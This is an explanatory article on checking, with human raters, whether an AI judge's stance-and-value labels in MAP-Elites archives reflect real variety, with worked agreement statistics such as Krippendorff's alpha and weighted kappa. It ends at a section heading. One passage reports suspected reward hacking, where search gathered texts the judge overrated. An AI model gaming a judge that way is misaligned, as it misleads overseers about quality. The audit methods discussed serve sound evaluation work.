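# Checking with human raters whether an AI judge's spread of stances and values is real

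## Archives of answers sorted by an AI judge, and what a human audit asks

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that produce many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen beforehand. Such an algorithm might look for the best short robot, the best tall robot, the best heavy one and so on, and return the whole collection, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for the single best solution. Researchers have since applied the idea to prose, using a language model to classify each text. The model can misclassify texts or draw distinctions that no reader would notice, which makes the collection look more varied than it is. Human raters can check whether the differences are real and noticeable to readers.

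### The four steps of MAP-Elites

Most of this work builds on an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in detail. The user picks a measure of quality and a few characteristics of interest, then cuts each characteristic into ranges or categories. The result is a grid, the archive. One compartment of the grid is a cell, or bin, and the best solution found so far for a cell is its elite. The algorithm puts some starting solutions into the grid and then repeats four steps, given here for written answers:

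1. Pick an answer from the archive at random.
2. Vary it to make a new answer.
3. Measure the new answer's quality and its characteristics, which determine its cell.
4. Keep the new answer if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, which then drops out.

Answers compete only with others in the same cell. The archive keeps a mediocre answer if it is alone in its cell, but discards a very good one if a slightly better answer has the same label. This preserves variety that an ordinary search would lose. It also makes the label as important as the score, because a mislabelled answer competes against the wrong rival or none at all.

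Mouret and Clune remark that each member of the archive is "by definition diverse, at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". That qualification is harmless for a robot's height, which can be measured with a ruler, but it is a serious problem for opinions sorted by an AI judge, because human raters may not agree with the sorting.

### How a language model became the ruler

The measuring step long kept the method from being used on prose. A programmer can compute a robot's height and mass, but nobody has a good formula for whether a story is closer to romance or to horror. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model to make such judgments. One of its experiments searched for short opinion pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based food. One prompt asked the model whether a text was a good piece on the topic, yes or no, and another asked whether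 its sentiment was positive or negative. For each question, the researchers computed a continuous score from the log probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible replies. The first score measured quality, and the second determined the text's cell.

A later experiment in the same work used plain categories. GPT-4 wrote the poems, chose a genre and a tone for each from lists of five, and rated each poem from 1 to 10. *DéjàQ* (2026), a system that evolves practice questions for training a language model, also runs MAP-Elites on a grid of categories.

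Language models can take part in such a search without judging anything. In *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), several models rewrite small programs that battle one another inside a simulated machine. The models supply only the variation, and anyone can rerun a battle to see which program wins. An opinion about traffic policy can't be tested this way, so someone has to read and classify it. In the systems discussed here, a language model, the judge, does this.

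### Why anyone would want this

Training that makes a language model more helpful and safer also tends to narrow what it writes, an effect called mode collapse. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), an ordinary open model asked 100 times to name a shade of blue gave about 18 different shades. After training that rewarded variety, the same model gave 40. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of perspectives taken from arguments, reviews studies in which training on human feedback also narrowed models' opinions, concentrating their survey answers on a few options and favouring majority views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews written by people and by models. Some models and prompts came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but the rarer ones remained disproportionately scarce.

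Someone who wants varied answers to a contested question, perhaps to prepare a public consultation, has little reason to expect them from asking a chatbot a hundred times. A quality-diversity search deliberately looks for unpopular answers, because it rewards filling any empty cell in its archive.

Pressure for variety can also produce fake variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that rewarding diversity alone can lead to irrelevant, long-winded or superficially different responses. Its training recipe therefore gives the diversity reward only to responses above a quality threshold and penalizes tricks such as switching language.

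### An invented example

In a made-up example that later sections reuse, a language model writes answers to the question "Should a city ban private cars from its centre?" A judge gives each answer one of five stance levels, from strongly against to strongly for, and one of twenty value labels, such as fairness, security or tradition. Each pair of stance and value is a cell, so there are 100 cells. When the search stops, 80 of them are filled according to the judge's labels.

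Coverage is the share of all cells that the answers fill, here 80%. Mouret and Clune divide by a smaller number, the number of cells that can be filled, because some combinations may not exist. For example, a robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible. If ten of the 100 combinations made no sense for car bans, coverage by their definition would be 80 out of 90, or 89%. Nobody knows how many cells can be filled for opinions, so the simpler definition is safer.

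An empty cell can mean that no such answer exists or that the search failed to find one. When a language model is the judge, it can also mean that the search found such answers but the judge put them in other cells.

The usual summary figure is the QD score, the sum of the best quality score in each cell, with empty cells counting as zero. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the highest possible score for the car-ban archive is 100. Eighty elites with an average quality of 0.7 give 56, and 62 elites with an average of 0.9 give 55.8, so the score alone doesn't show whether an archive has many cells filled or high average quality. The judge also supplies both the quality scores and the cell labels. An error in a quality score distorts the sum, and an error in a label can add a whole term by filling a cell that should be empty.

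### Four questions under one name

In a human audit, people who cannot see the judge's labels rate a sample of the same answers. What they should do with those answers depends on what the auditor wants to know, and "is the variety real?" turns out to be four questions:

- Is each answer in the right cell?
- Can people tell neighbouring cells apart?
- Does the set as a whole look varied?
- Are the positions ones that people hold?

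An archive can do well on one of these and badly on another, so we can conclude little from one good score in one audit.

The audit first checks whether each answer is in the right cell. Raters read an answer along with definitions of the stance levels and value labels, and choose one of each. Suppose the archive contains the answer "By all means ban the cars, and let the ambulances take the tram." The judge misses the sarcasm and files it under strongly for, but almost any human reader would file it under strongly against. Now suppose that 25 of the 80 answers are similarly misfiled, and that each belongs in a cell that already holds a correctly filed answer. Only 55 cells then hold an answer that belongs there, and coverage falls from 80% to 55%. The archive would still look just as varied to someone reading through it, because all 80 answers are still there.

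The reverse happens when the grid is too fine. For example, two of the twenty value labels might be "fairness" and "equality", and raters might be given a written rule that fairness means people get what they deserve and equality means everyone gets the same. With this rule, raters may well sort the answers just as the judge did. But if they see one answer from each cell without the rule and are asked whether the two make different points, they may see no difference. If raters can perceive only twelve different values among the twenty labels, the grid has only 60 cells they can tell apart, so the 80 filled cells cannot be 80 different kinds of answer.

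In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, equal steps on the model's sentiment scale did not match equal changes in the text, so the researchers made the bins narrower towards the ends. From their own reading of the texts, they judged that the uneven bins fitted human perception better. This is sensible engineering, but it builds the researchers' sense of a noticeable difference into the grid before any rater sees it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that dividing respondents into ever smaller groups requires stronger evidence, and that a model that invents differences between groups who in fact agree amplifies stereotypes. The same caution seems right for value labels.

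Whether the whole set looks varied is a separate question. For example, 80 answers might all open by granting that cars are convenient, change direction with "however", and close with a call for balance, differing only in the value in the middle. Each answer would be in the right cell, and a rater could tell any two apart, but anyone who read ten in a row would find them repetitive.

Researchers mostly use software to answer this question. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and average the distances between pairs. By this measure, the debate strategies evolved in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) scored 0.366, against 0.296 for strategies generated without evolution. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, the archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average distance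 barely changed after about the first 100 evaluations. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that a language model decided which entries were new enough to admit, and it kept admitting distinct entries from within the region the archive already covered. I would not call those later entries fake on this evidence, because an average distance can stay flat while real but smaller differences accumulate. Only human readers could judge whether these differences matter.

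The embedding is at least a different instrument from the judge. *EliteReplay* (2026) requires this separation. A language model helps assign each solution to a cell during the search, but the final measure of diversity doesn't use a language model as a labeller. An archive scored only with the labels used to build it is almost certain to look diverse.

The last question is whether anyone outside the archive holds the views in it. For example, an answer might support the ban out of respect for the city's medieval founders, who walked everywhere. It belongs under "strongly for" and "tradition", and nobody would confuse it with its neighbours, but there may be no resident of any city who supports a ban for that reason.

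Wu and Bodhwani give two ratios for this, both based on how many of the viewpoints that people support also appear among those the model generated. Coverage is that overlap as a share of the supported viewpoints, and what they call validity is the overlap as a share of the generated ones. Suppose residents hold 12 distinct positions on the car ban, the 80 answers reduce to 30 distinct positions once paraphrases are merged, and 9 positions appear on both lists. Coverage is then 9 out of 12, or 75%, and validity is 9 out of 30, or 30%. Neither ratio can be calculated from the 80 filled cells, and both depend on who drew up the list of 12. Wu and Bodhwani also want automated judges checked against people, especially on perspectives the judge does not know well.

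The three missing positions may have been displaced by answers with the same stance and value. "Exempt residents" and "ban cars only at weekends", for example, could both be mildly for and both appeal to fairness, so they would compete for one cell and only one would be kept. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* acknowledges that a search explores only the axes its user specified. When its stories varied by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which is what a writer would care about.

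### Agreement is not yet accuracy

Two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, help in reading any audit. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Much of the checking in this field concerns the judge's reliability. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4's quality ratings of the same poem varied by no more than one point between calls. The system in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) keeps three evaluations of every archive entry, compares entries by their median quality, and periodically re-evaluates a tenth of its elites. These are good precautions against randomness, but they don't help if the judge misreads the sarcastic answer about ambulances in all three evaluations.

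Human raters can also be reliable but wrong. Suppose that every rater files any answer mentioning children under security, including one arguing that families with prams have as much right to the street as drivers. The raters agree completely, but the label is wrong because the argument is about fairness. To catch such errors, an auditor could ask raters to mark the words that decided their choice, or include answers by people who have already stated their own position and reasons.

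Human–human agreement is the benchmark for judge–human agreement, after correcting both for chance. If two people reading the same answers choose the same value label for only six in ten, a judge that matches either of them six times in ten is doing about as well as a person would, and the low agreement may be due to the labels.

"Reliability" and "validity" both have other meanings in this literature. Mouret and Clune use "reliability" for how close a run's solution in each cell comes to the best known solution for that cell. Wu and Bodhwani use "validity" for the ratio given above, which is a property of a set of viewpoints. From here on, both words have their measurement senses.

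A judge that is valid on ordinary text may also be less valid on an archive. The search makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever scores highest, so it will tend to collect texts that the judge overrates. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports suspected reward hacking of this kind, in which some texts may have received near-perfect scores for phrasing that a human reader would not reward. The audit sample has to come from the archive itself, because ordinary text, such as newspaper letters about traffic, is easier to judge than the 80 elites.

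## Measuring agreement on an ordered stance scale

Each cell in the car-ban archive is identified by two coordinates, one of which is a stance level from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). Because the levels are ordered, some of a judge's mistakes are larger than others. Rating a mildly supportive answer "strongly for" is a small mistake. Giving that same rating to the sarcastic answer about ambulances, which is strongly against the ban, is the largest possible mistake on the scale.

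The simplest statistic, percent agreement, is the share of answers on which the judge and a human rater choose the same level. It counts all disagreements equally, whatever their size. It also includes matches that happen by chance, and two people who picked levels at random would still match on about one answer in five. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and can take the size of a disagreement into account. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure for such work because it can handle any number of raters, several types of scale and missing ratings.

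### Two judges that match a person equally often

Suppose a human rater and two judges each label the same ten answers about the car ban:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Each judge matches the human on six answers out of ten. Judge A misses the other four by one level each. Judge B misses three by two levels and one by four, rating an answer that is strongly against the ban as "strongly for". Judge A is better, but percent agreement is 60% for both.

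### Building alpha

The general formula is short:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two labels on the same answer. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from all the labels collected, whichever answers they came from. Alpha is 1 if raters never differ on the same answer, 0 if their labels on the same answer differ as much as randomly drawn labels do, and negative if they differ more than that.

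The simplest version is nominal alpha, which treats the levels as unordered categories. A pair of labels counts as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Judge A and the human differ on four answers in ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.4.

For the expected disagreement, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a coincidence table. Every answer goes in twice, once with the human's label first and once with the judge's label first, so the table doesn't depend on who gave which label. The second answer, for example, adds one entry to the cell for 1 and 2 and another to the cell for 2 and 1. Ten answers make 20 entries:

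| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Each total is the number of times the human and judge A together used that level. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to draw two of these 20 labels in order, and the two labels differ in 318 of them. The expected disagreement is therefore 318 ÷ 380, or 0.84, and nominal alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.84 = 0.52.

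Judge B used each level as often as judge A did and also has four mismatches, so its nominal alpha is 0.52 too.

### Giving large mistakes more weight

Ordinal alpha replaces the 0 or 1 with a distance. Calculating it starts with sorting all 20 labels from lowest to highest. The four 1s take places 1 to 4, so the mid-rank of level 1 is 2.5, the middle of those places.

| Level | Labels | Places | Mid-rank |
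|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1–4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5–8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9–11 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 12–15 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 16–20 | 18 |

The distance between two levels is the squared difference between their mid-ranks. Confusing 1 with 2 counts as a disagreement of 4², or 16, while confusing 1 with 5 counts as 15.5², or 240.25, about fifteen times as much.

Judge A confused 1 with 2 twice, 3 with 4 once and 4 with 5 once. Those four mistakes cost 16 + 16 + 12.25 + 20.25 = 64.5, which averages 6.45 over the ten answers. Judge B's four mistakes cost 240.25 + 49 + 56.25 + 49 = 394.5, an average of 39.45. Two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ by 67.16 on average, so

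- ordinal alpha for judge A is 1 − 6.45 ÷ 67.16 = 0.90
- ordinal alpha for judge B is 1 − 39.45 ÷ 67.16 = 0.41

Both versions of alpha are worth computing because the gap between them reflects the size of a judge's mistakes. Judge A's alpha rises from 0.52 to 0.90 because its mistakes are near misses, while Judge B's falls from 0.52 to 0.41 because its mistakes are larger than the typical difference between two unequal labels in the pool.

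Mid-ranks use only the order of the levels and how many labels each one received. Subtracting the level numbers instead would treat the step from strongly against to mildly against as equal to the step from mildly against to neutral, and nobody has measured whether it is. Krippendorff's interval version does subtract the level numbers and square the result, but it makes little difference here, giving 0.91 for judge A and 0.39 for judge B.

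Ordinal and interval alpha can differ greatly when the labels are lopsided. Suppose 90 labels out of 100 are neutral, five are mildly for and five are strongly for. The mid-ranks are then 45.5, 93 and 98. Ordinal alpha gives a penalty of 47.5² for confusing neutral with mildly for, but only 5², about a ninetieth as much, for confusing mildly for with strongly for. A judge that can't separate the two rare levels would therefore barely lower ordinal alpha. This is a problem for an archive, whose purpose is to fill rare cells, so an auditor with lopsided labels should report interval alpha as well. Some software, such as the R package *krippendorffsalpha*, also accepts user-defined distances. An auditor could use these to penalize mistakes more heavily when they move an answer from one side of the debate to the other.

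### More raters and missing ratings

An answer with two labels supplies one pair, while an answer with three or more supplies several. To keep answers with many raters from dominating, Krippendorff divides each pair's entry by one less than the number of ratings on that answer. If three people label an answer 4, 4 and 5, there are six ordered pairs, each counting one half. The answer therefore adds 1 to each of the cells (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 4), for a total of 3, or one for each rating.

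The same rule handles missing ratings. An answer with two ratings adds 2 to the table's total, and an answer with only one is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate twelve items but leave out seven of the 48 possible ratings. One of the remaining 41 is the only rating of its item, so 40 enter the calculation. Nominal alpha is 0.743 and ordinal alpha is 0.815.

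An audit can therefore divide the answers among several raters, as long as at least two rate each one. The method assumes that missing ratings are unrelated to how hard an answer is to rate. If raters skip the answers they find ambiguous, or tick "can't tell" and the auditor treats those ticks as missing, the remaining answers are the easy ones and alpha will be too high. Any report should give the number of "can't tell" ratings alongside alpha.

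### How much one answer can matter

Ten answers are far too few to rely on. Judge B's alpha is as low as 0.41 largely because of a single answer, the second, which the human labelled 1 and judge B labelled 5. The ordinal alpha for the other nine is 0.70.

A bootstrap interval shows how unstable alpha is. The auditor draws ten answers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and computes alpha again. After a few thousand draws, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. About a third of the draws would leave out judge B's worst mistake, so judge B's interval would be very wide.

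Each draw has to take a whole answer with all its ratings, because ratings of the same text aren't independent. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed this principle when they tested AI judges that mark formulas proposed by language models. For one kind of mark, they had 892 checks from 135 submissions, and they resampled the submissions. An archive may need something similar, because several elites may descend from the same answer and share a sentence that the judge misreads. Calculating an interval as if these elites were independent will make it too narrow, so resampling whole families of answers would be safer.

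In a small sample, a single disagreement can also change alpha a lot. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge that decides whether a system has removed planted errors from descriptions of biological pathways. Two biologists labelled 20 items yes or no, and alpha between them was 0.90, which means they disagreed on exactly one item. A second disagreement would have lowered alpha to about 0.80 at best. *Tiny Moves* rightly treats the result as a sanity check.

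### A judge that is always one step too high

Judge C has a different fault, which is that it labels every answer one point higher than a human does. The human labels eight answers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and judge C labels them 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

The correlation between the two sets of labels is 1, because correlation measures only whether the labels rise and fall together. Ordinal alpha counts the shift as disagreement, but each mistake is small. The average squared distance between the two labels on an answer is 12.5, against 43.2 for labels drawn at random, so alpha is 1 − 12.5 ÷ 43.2 = 0.71, which looks acceptable even though every answer is in the wrong cell.

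A plain table of human labels against judge labels makes the fault obvious:

| | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Judge: 4 | Judge: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 1** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Human: 2** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Human: 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Human: 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Human: 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correct labels would lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is empty here. Unlike the coincidence table above, where each answer appears in both orders, this table shows which rater chose the higher level.

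Coverage would not reveal the problem either, because the human's ratings and judge C's each occupy four stance levels, though not the same four.

A constant shift can be at least partly corrected. Subtracting one from each of judge C's labels makes all eight match the human's. But the sample has no answers that the human would label "strongly for". Since the scale has no level 6, judge C would presumably label such answers 5, the same as mildly supportive ones, and subtraction couldn't separate the two groups. Judge B's errors go in both directions and cross the middle of the scale, so no simple correction would fix them.

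### What other statistics make of the same labels

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of alpha. Kappa also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it handles only two raters and calculates expected disagreement from how often each rater uses each level, whereas alpha pools the raters' labels. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. A two-level disagreement counts twice as much as a one-level disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each rater's labels with ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks move together.

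| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Agreement within one level | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Average judge label minus human label | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

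Quadratic kappa and ordinal alpha are close for all three judges, so the choice between them matters little here. The choice of weights matters much more, as Judge C gets 0.71 with quadratic weights and 0.33 with linear ones. Squaring gives its one-level misses very little weight relative to the large differences expected by chance. Readers therefore can't properly interpret a "weighted kappa" unless the paper names the weights.

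Of the measures in the table, only nominal alpha and exact agreement fully expose judge C, but they don't distinguish judge A from judge B. An archive needs more than either these measures or the ones that account for distance on the scale can provide alone. A near miss is better than a large one for someone reading the answers, but it still puts an answer in the wrong cell.

Huang and colleagues used one of their AI judges to score how much of a hidden scientific law a model had recovered, on five ordered levels from "unrelated or invalid" to "complete". Five researchers labelled 135 of the same submissions without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched their majority label on 66.7% of submissions and came within one level on 98.5%, and quadratic kappa was 0.84. Huang and colleagues argue that exact agreement understates the judge's performance because it treats an adjacent level the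 same as a distant one. That is fair when the scores will be averaged, but if the levels were used to file answers in an archive, a third of the answers would be misfiled. The paper includes a table of human against judge labels, which shows where the mistakes fall.

### How high is high enough?

Under Krippendorff's usual cut-offs, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. On a scale with five equally common levels, a nominal alpha of 0.800 corresponds to about 84% exact agreement and 0.667 to about 73%.

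The rationale comes from content analysis, where people code newspaper articles and similar texts by hand. Krippendorff observed that when coding reliability was below 0.800, correlations between two coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant. Random coding errors weaken the measured correlations, and with enough errors a study can no longer detect real relationships. He also held that the cut-off should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, and the two figures are a convention for people who don't know how much that is.

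This reasoning applies only loosely to an archive because it assumes that errors are random, and judge C's are perfectly systematic. Judge C misfiled all eight answers, yet its ordinal alpha of 0.71 falls in the range for tentative conclusions. Judge A's ordinal alpha is well above 0.800, even though it misfiled four answers in ten. An auditor who wants to apply the cut-offs to cell assignment should at least apply them to nominal alpha as well, and neither judge would pass.

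How much a mistake matters also depends on how the archive is used. A city official who uses it to brainstorm arguments before a consultation can tolerate some misfiled answers, because a person will read them all. A researcher who reports that a new search method raised coverage from 75% to 80% is relying on five cells in 100, and a small number of wrong labels could account for the whole difference.

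If human raters don't reach the agreement cut-off with each other, the labels are too vague to support firm conclusions, even when the judge does as well as a person. Replacing the judge won't help, but clearer definitions or fewer levels might.

### When nearly every answer gets the same label

Alpha can be very low even when two raters agree on almost every answer. Suppose a human and a judge each label 100 answers "for" or "against". They both label 94 answers "for" and disagree on the other six. Agreement is 94%, but alpha is −0.03. In a second set of 100 answers, they agree on 47 "for" labels and 47 "against" labels, and again disagree on six. Agreement is still 94%, but alpha is 0.88.

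In the first set, 97% of all labels are "for", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 6% of the time. The human and the judge also differ 6% of the time, so alpha is about zero.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem for Cohen's kappa in 1990, and many statisticians regard it as a defect. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints about paradoxes in kappa and alpha have grown since 2013. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng analysed 22 agreement statistics, 18 of which correct for chance in some way. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022), Zhao, Feng and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the popular statistics assume raters guess deliberately and as much as possible, whereas real raters guess reluctantly, when they can't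 decide. On this view, the correction for chance removes agreement that the raters reached by reading.

Kilem Gwet, another critic, proposed the AC1 statistic, which corrects less for chance agreement the more one category dominates. AC1 is 0.94 for the first set of answers and 0.88 for the second.

Krippendorff replies that, by his definition, alpha is 0 when raters can't distinguish the items or label them at random. In the first set of answers, the human and the judge never agree that an answer is against the ban, so nothing in the data shows that they can recognise one. He has also proposed using alpha alongside measures of how much information a set of ratings gives about reliability, since ratings that hardly vary give very little.

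Suppose a judge labels all 100 answers "for" without reading them, and the human rater labels six of them "against". Agreement is again 94%, with an AC1 of 0.94 and an alpha of −0.03. Percent agreement and AC1 don't distinguish this judge from one that reads carefully and mislabels six hard answers.

Both sides are right about different questions. The 94% agreement is a good measure of how many labels in this set are wrong, and an alpha near zero is misleading on that point. But the set contains almost no evidence about whether the judge can tell supporters from opponents, and the low alpha is a fair warning of that. An archive depends on this ability, because its variety consists of the answers that the judge labels as uncommon stances.

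The practical remedy is a sample in which no label dominates. Huang and colleagues spread their 135 items evenly across the levels the judge had assigned. They note that the resulting figures therefore describe the sample, not the judge's average performance on everything it scores. How many answers to take from each cell is a separate sampling problem.

### Law students and AI judges

The dispute over low alphas has a recent practical example. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court reasons through such cases in four steps, which include deciding whether the state's interference was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Across 22 cases, three senior law students rated how comprehensively the model carried out each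 step, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. They also rated how concise the whole assessment was. Three AI judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated the assessments using the same instructions.

| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Alpha among the judges | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Spearman correlation of each judge with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

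On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the students did, but none tracked the students' average closely. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable without being valid, and that their agreement reflects a pattern common to models rather than human judgment.

The students' alpha was 0.09, which would normally discredit a study. Raina and colleagues call it an artefact of the narrow range of scores, since most ratings were 4 or 5, and point out that the students came within one point of each other 87% of the time. The narrow range does explain the low alpha, but the 87% doesn't show that the ratings are reliable, because students choosing between 4 and 5 at random would always come within one point of each other. Better evidence that the ratings mean something is that all three students ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order,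 as did all three judges. Averages over many ratings can be sound even when the single ratings are mostly noise, but filing answers in an archive depends on single ratings.

Noise in the students' ratings also makes the judges look worse. Standard psychometric formulas give a rough estimate of how much, if we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater and assume that the students' errors are independent. The average of three students would then have a reliability of 3 × 0.09 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a flawless judge's expected correlation with that average would be only √0.23, or 0.48. For judges whose own reliability is 0.41, the expected correlation would be about √(0.41 × 0.23), or 0.31, if they measured exactly the same quality as the students.

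The actual correlations were 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. They are a little lower than 0.31 on the whole, but with 22 cases the difference is hardly decisive. So the study doesn't establish that the judges follow a pattern of their own. They may, or the judges and the students may be rating the same thing while the students' ratings are too noisy to show it. Raina and colleagues propose recruiting more raters and more experienced ones, which would help settle the question.

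The conciseness ratings show a milder version of judge C's fault. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 rated conciseness 0.54 points lower than the students did and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated it 0.44 points higher, a gap of nearly a full point on a five-point scale. This gap doesn't affect the judges' correlations with the students (0.24 and 0.28), but it does lower the alpha among the judges, which is 0.08. Some of the disagreement may have other causes.

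### Why one combined figure won't do

It is tempting to put all the raters, human and AI, into one table and report a single alpha. *Tiny Moves* shows what that can hide. In a second check, the two biologists and the AI judge examined 27 steps from five biological pathways and decided, among other things, whether a model's text named the right inputs for each reaction. Dobrowolska and colleagues report the pairs separately as well as together:

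| Feature of the reaction | Biologist and biologist | Judge and each biologist | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.93 | 0.41 and 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Outputs | 0.63 | 0.35 and 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Direction | 0.85 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Type | 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.62 | 0.69 |

For inputs, the biologists agreed almost perfectly with each other, and the combined alpha was 0.61 because the judge disagreed with them. On its own, that figure would suggest a task that everyone finds moderately difficult. The researchers reviewed the labels with the biologists and found two definite differences of interpretation. The biologists were stricter than the judge about short-lived complexes of molecules, where they didn't accept a mention of the parts as a mention of the whole. For families of proteins, the judge was stricter and rejected a specific member that the biologists accepted as an example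 of the family. An auditor could try to fix both differences by rewriting the judge's instructions, but wouldn't have known to look for them from the combined alpha alone.

For the type of reaction, by contrast, the judge agreed with the biologists nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The combined alpha barely reflects this difference, at 0.69 for type of reaction and 0.61 for inputs.

In all four rows, the combined alpha is almost exactly the average of the three pairwise alphas, so it depends on how many people take part. With five biologists instead of two, and still one judge, ten of the fifteen pairs would be human–human. If the biologists still agreed at 0.93 and the judge agreed with each of them at about 0.45, the combined alpha would rise from 0.61 to around 0.77 without any improvement in the judge.

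Separate figures still have to be comparable. In the legal study, 0.09 and 0.41 are both alphas for individual raters, but 0.16 to 0.33 are correlations with an average of three people, so they can't be compared directly with the alphas. Huang and colleagues use quadratic kappa throughout, and report 0.84 between the judge and the majority label of five experts, and 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts. A majority label is steadier than any one person's, so the judge's test is easier. It would be fairer to compare the judge and a human rater with the same remaining raters, as formal tests of whether a judge can replace an annotator do.

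## The human study of Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback

Checking AI-judged archives of prose with human raters goes back to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, written in 2023 and published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Its search method, QDAIF, used two language models from the company Aleph Alpha. A model with 13 billion parameters wrote the texts, and one with 70 billion, which the researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, judged them. Both are weak by the standards of 2026, so the study's agreement rates are a poor guide to current judges. Its design is still useful, because anyone who audits an archive today faces the same choices.

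The raters saw texts from three kinds of archive, each with a single axis divided into 20 bins. One kind held opinion pieces about eating vegetables, arranged from negative to positive. The other two held short stories about a spy and a politician, arranged from horror to romance in one and from a tragic ending to a happy one in the other. The study left out the poems that GPT-4 had sorted, as well as an archive of stories sorted by both genre and ending, the one most like the car-ban archive.

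### Five texts from each search

The study covered 28 experiments, each applying one search method or a simpler baseline to one kind of text. From each experiment's five runs, the researchers took the one with the median QD score and picked five texts from it. Six annotators split the texts so that two people rated each one independently, giving 280 annotations in total.

An annotator first scored a text's quality from 1 to 5, considering its flow, its plot, any repetition and whether it kept to the topic. The annotator then chose one of three categories, such as negative, positive or neither. The two annotators' quality scores differed by 0.9 points on average. The scores were two points apart on 15% of texts and three points apart on 5%.

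The annotators were co-authors and selected colleagues, who saw only the texts and the instructions. This kept them from copying the judge's labels, but it couldn't always hide which method had produced a text. One version of the search kept repeating phrases from its own prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece", and a co-author might well recognise that, so outside raters would have been safer.

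### From 20 bins to three categories

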